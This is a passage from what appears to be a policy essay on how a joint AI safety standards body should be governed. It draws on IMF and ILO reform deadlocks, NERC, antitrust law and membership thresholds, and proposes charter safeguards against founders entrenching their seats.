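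Even this increase needed the consent of members with 85% of quotas. IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) reports that 132 countries with 72.78% had consented by 29 October 2025. The United States, which has about 17.4% of quotas (slightly more than its share of votes), had not. The other 58 countries that had not consented could not have supplied the missing 12.22 points without it. The IMF later moved the deadline to 15 November 2026, according to *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (Yaregal, 2026). In mid-October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration was still working to secure approval from Congress.

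Brazil wants the IMF's seventeenth quota review to redistribute votes. *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026), a Brazilian news report, says redistribution isn't advancing because the countries with more power don't want to give any up. Bessent said that any future realignment should reflect countries' positions in the world economy and use a new quota formula, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*. His proposal sounds reasonable, but members that expect to lose votes could argue about the formula for a long time.

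The veto may also have kept the United States in the IMF. GZERO Media notes that President Trump withdrew from 66 international bodies early in his second term but stayed in the IMF, where the American veto makes membership more attractive. The IMF has scaled back its work on climate and gender under American pressure. If an AI body gave its largest developer a similar veto, it might keep that developer as a member but become reluctant to upset it.

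### The International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, has a Governing Body with 28 government members, 14 employer members and 14 worker members. Ten of the government seats belong to states "of chief industrial importance": Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States. The other governments elect members to the remaining 18.

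In 1986 the ILO's conference adopted an amendment that would abolish the reserved seats and double the Governing Body to 112 members. The amendment takes effect only if two thirds of the member states ratify it, including at least five of the ten that hold reserved seats. Well over 100 countries have ratified it, but for decades India and Italy were the only holders of reserved seats to do so. The ILO's *High-Level Event to promote the ratification of the 1986 Instrument of Amendment* announced another attempt to win ratifications in June 2026.

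Six of the ten states can keep the reserved seats by doing nothing, whatever the other 177 members want. They don't have to defend the seats publicly or even vote. The enlargement of the International Atomic Energy Agency's board has also been pending for decades because too few members have ratified it.

The IMF and the ILO are well-known cases because reform stalled, so they can't show how often founders entrench themselves. Intelsat's formula reduced the American share without a dispute over each change, and the Partnership on AI's founders opened their seats to others after about five years. At the IMF and the ILO, however, reform needed the consent of those with the most to lose, and an AI charter should avoid that requirement.

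### When founders' seats outlast the transition

In Thomas's plan, a statute would end the founders' transitional seats, so the founders could not keep them just by blocking an amendment. But he suggests starting a voluntary body before Congress acts, and he says its members would gain an advantage in setting norms "likely to persist through formal recognition". Its seats could persist too, because by the time Congress wrote a statute, the body would have staff, tests and sitting governors, and recognising it as it stood would be easier than reorganising it.

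NERC, the power grid's self-regulatory organisation, is a more encouraging precedent. Utilities founded it as a voluntary council in 1968, and in 2006 federal regulators chose it to write mandatory standards under a law Congress passed in 2005. By then NERC had replaced its industry board with independent trustees. The industry seems to have accepted that it could not both keep control of the board and get legal power over every utility. The government can press for such changes most effectively before it recognises a body, because afterwards it depends on its staff and rules.

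The White House Accord could cause a similar problem, even though it creates no joint board. *Incumbent Advantage*, by aicentral, cites a line saying that the Accord's measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". If Congress did that, the six signatories would have defined rules that they already met, and rivals would have to pay to catch up. The commentary treats the Accord as a deliberate strategy but doesn't prove that it was one. A requirement to hire an outside auditor may be worthwhile even if large companies find it easy to meet. Still, Congress should ask companies that did not sign how much each measure would cost them before making it compulsory.

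### Who decides what a frontier developer is

Incumbents could keep their majority by controlling the definition of membership. Suppose the largest models of developers A to E took 40, 15, 6, 2 and 0.6 times $10^{26}$ operations to train. At Thomas's threshold of $10^{26}$, A to D are members. Each has one vote, so A and B need one more for a majority. If the body raises the threshold to $5 \times 10^{26}$, D loses its membership and A and B can outvote C. They could defend the change, perhaps sincerely, by saying that only the very largest models are dangerous.

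Incumbents could also lower the threshold to burden smaller rivals with compliance costs. Safety testing that costs $30 million a year would take 0.3% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 30% at one that earns $100 million. In Thomas's finished system, the same threshold determines who votes and who must comply, which limits both tactics. If incumbents exclude D, they also free it from the costs, and if they add a small rival, they also give it a vote.

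That balance disappears if the rules reach companies that aren't members. Thomas proposes that, even before Congress acts, the government could refuse to buy AI from companies that don't meet approved standards. A developer below the membership threshold that wanted government contracts would have to follow standards it had no vote on. Insurers and large customers could put the same pressure on companies outside the planned Standards Authority. According to 李, some people in the industry already fear that the Authority will become a barrier to entry and make it hard for open-source developers to help write its standards.

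In *The “Safety” Cartel*, aicentral argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a rival's model passes it. For example, the company could favour a test that its own models handle well, even if another test would reveal more danger.

Whether membership grows also depends on the type of threshold. Computing tends to become cheaper, so more companies will probably pass a fixed threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, and incumbents would have to act to keep them out. If a charter instead admitted only developers whose models came close to the best one, membership might never grow beyond four or five, in which case the founders would always be able to block amendments.

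Thomas proposes that the supervisor should control the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capability. The industry body could give advice but not decide. This is better than letting members choose their own electorate, since an agency has no seats on the board to protect. But the president controls the agency, so an administration could use the threshold to punish one developer or spare another. The agency would also get much of its technical information from companies that are already members.

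Thomas wants the supervisor's rulemaking to have a reasoned basis and courts to review disputes. A statute could apply the same safeguards to every change in the threshold. The Standards Authority has no supervisor, so its independent members could set the threshold instead, if the charter required them to publish the data they used and let excluded companies appeal to an arbitrator.

### What antitrust law allows

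Antitrust law gives excluded rivals another way to challenge a joint body. Under the main statute, the Sherman Act, courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices, without considering claimed benefits. But they usually judge joint ventures and research collaborations under the *rule of reason*, which compares the harm to competition with the benefits, as CEI, a free-market think tank, told federal agencies in May 2026.

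A company that packs a vote at a private standards body can face antitrust liability. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the US National Fire Protection Association and vote against approving plastic conduit in its electrical code. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the leading steel producer had no antitrust immunity for packing the vote. An AI developer that packed a vote to exclude a rival's model could face a similar lawsuit, but such suits take years, and a start-up might run out of money first.

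Agreements to slow AI development carry more antitrust risk than agreements on tests. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could treat commitments to slow the development of AI capabilities as agreements to restrict output or innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives research ventures and standards bodies what Holland & Knight considers only partial protection, mainly through the rule of reason and lower damages for groups that notify the government.

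The closest official guidance is a 2014 statement on cybersecurity by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes the statement as a useful model for sharing vulnerabilities, but warns that it does not necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. The table gives a rough ranking based on these sources.

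| What developers do together | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Share technical details of attacks and vulnerabilities | Low |
| Carry out joint safety research | Fairly low |
| Write a common safety standard | Depends mainly on whether it shuts out rivals without good reason |
| Agree to delay releases or slow training | High |
| Exchange prices, costs or business plans | High |

Companies had broader guidance until December 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines, which described "safety zones" for some collaborations. The agencies began work on replacements in February 2026 and asked for public comments, according to DLA Piper (2026). CEI asked for a safe harbour covering AI safety and security, while AAI, an antitrust research group, recommended no safe harbours.

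Another submission, from the research centre ICLE, proposed a 25% market-share threshold for research collaborations. If the threshold applied to the partners' combined share, and market share were measured by computing power, the rule would not protect even C, D and E in the running example, which hold 13%, 9% and 5% of the industry's computing power, or 27% together. A market-share limit makes sense when the main worry is monopoly, but a safety body has to include the largest developers to be of much use.

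In the autumn of 2026, American officials were sceptical of an antitrust exemption but open to coordination on safety. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, as a personal opinion, that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Justice Department antitrust head Stanley Woodward suggested that existing law could accommodate safety coordination and said any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". According to Mondaq, the department was reportedly considering updated guidance. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether the agencies needed to give clearer guidance.

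The companies disagree about whether they need a waiver. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said its safety work with Google and Anthropic did not require one, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect the sharing of information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the sponsors had added it to the annual defence bill. As described, the senators' bill would not cover a joint body's rules on seats or membership.

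Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that fear of liability discourages useful joint work, and a narrow protection for sharing information would help. A general exemption for the Standards Authority would also protect its founders if they used membership rules to exclude competitors. The Supreme Court's *Dental Examiners* ruling required active state supervision for state boards controlled by practitioners to have immunity, and Congress could require at least as much of a private body run by three developers.

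### Rules that should be hard to change

Some entrenchment is useful. If a board with 15 independent and 10 industry members could amend its charter by a simple majority of 13, all 10 industry members and three independents could cut the number of independent seats to nine, giving industry permanent control. Developers would have the strongest motive to try this just after the board had blocked a valuable model, when its independence mattered most.

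If any change to the independent majority required the support of 12 of the 15 independents, four of them could block it. The charter would also have to protect the amendment rule, or a simple majority could lower the threshold at one meeting and change the seats at the next.

Unlike the ILO's rigidity, this kind protects a balance between groups rather than particular holders. Nobody owns an independent seat, and its holder leaves when the term ends. A permanent seat for Google or a veto for the largest developer protects a particular company even after the reasons for favouring it no longer apply.

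But a rule that is hard to change can also preserve a mistake. If the charter's definition of independence covered salaries and shares but not free computing time, developers could give it to independent members without breaking the charter, and a few members who benefited could block a correction. The board could let a simple majority tighten the definition and require a larger one to loosen it. However, a "tighter" rule that excluded anyone who had ever worked for a developer might remove the independent members who best understood the models. Someone without a seat, such as an arbitrator, would have to decide which changes counted as tightening.

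### Remedies and how they fail

If founders' seats have an expiry date, the founders lose them unless the date is extended. This safeguard fails if the founders can extend the date themselves. The IMF's Executive Board can move its quota deadline by a majority of the votes cast, and has done so repeatedly. Those extensions kept a reform from lapsing, but founders with the same power could use it to keep their seats. Any extension should therefore require a majority of the independents and, separately, a majority of the members that are not founders.

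Regular review accomplishes little if the people with seats conduct it. The IMF has to review quotas at least every five years, yet its fifteenth review ended in 2020 with no increase and its sixteenth left relative shares unchanged. An outside panel would have less to lose, but a board could ignore its advice. The charter could make the panel's recommendation take effect after six months unless the board rejected it by a two-thirds vote. The choice of panel would then be very important, and reviewers who hoped to work for a developer might avoid recommending major changes.

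Term limits for individual members don't stop a company from keeping its seat, because it can replace one employee with another who has the same instructions. Limiting how long a company can hold a seat would work better where many companies qualify. With five developers and ten seats, the board would soon run out of eligible companies. An eight-year limit would prevent independent members from staying permanently, but they could still choose successors who agree with them.

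Letting someone outside the board change its seats addresses the cause most directly. For an official body, Congress could keep that power, and the supervisor could propose changes to Congress. But Congress may not act for years, and a supervisor that could change seats alone could remove critics of the administration. The full membership could vote on changes instead, as long as the charter did not follow the ILO in requiring the current seat-holders' consent, but this works badly while nearly all the members are founders.

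An expiry date on the founders' seats seems the most practical remedy for the Standards Authority, because its three founders can write one into the charter without waiting for Congress. If nobody else has joined by that date, the independents could decide alone whether to extend them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably find this easiest to accept before launch, while none of them knows which will still be leading developers by then.
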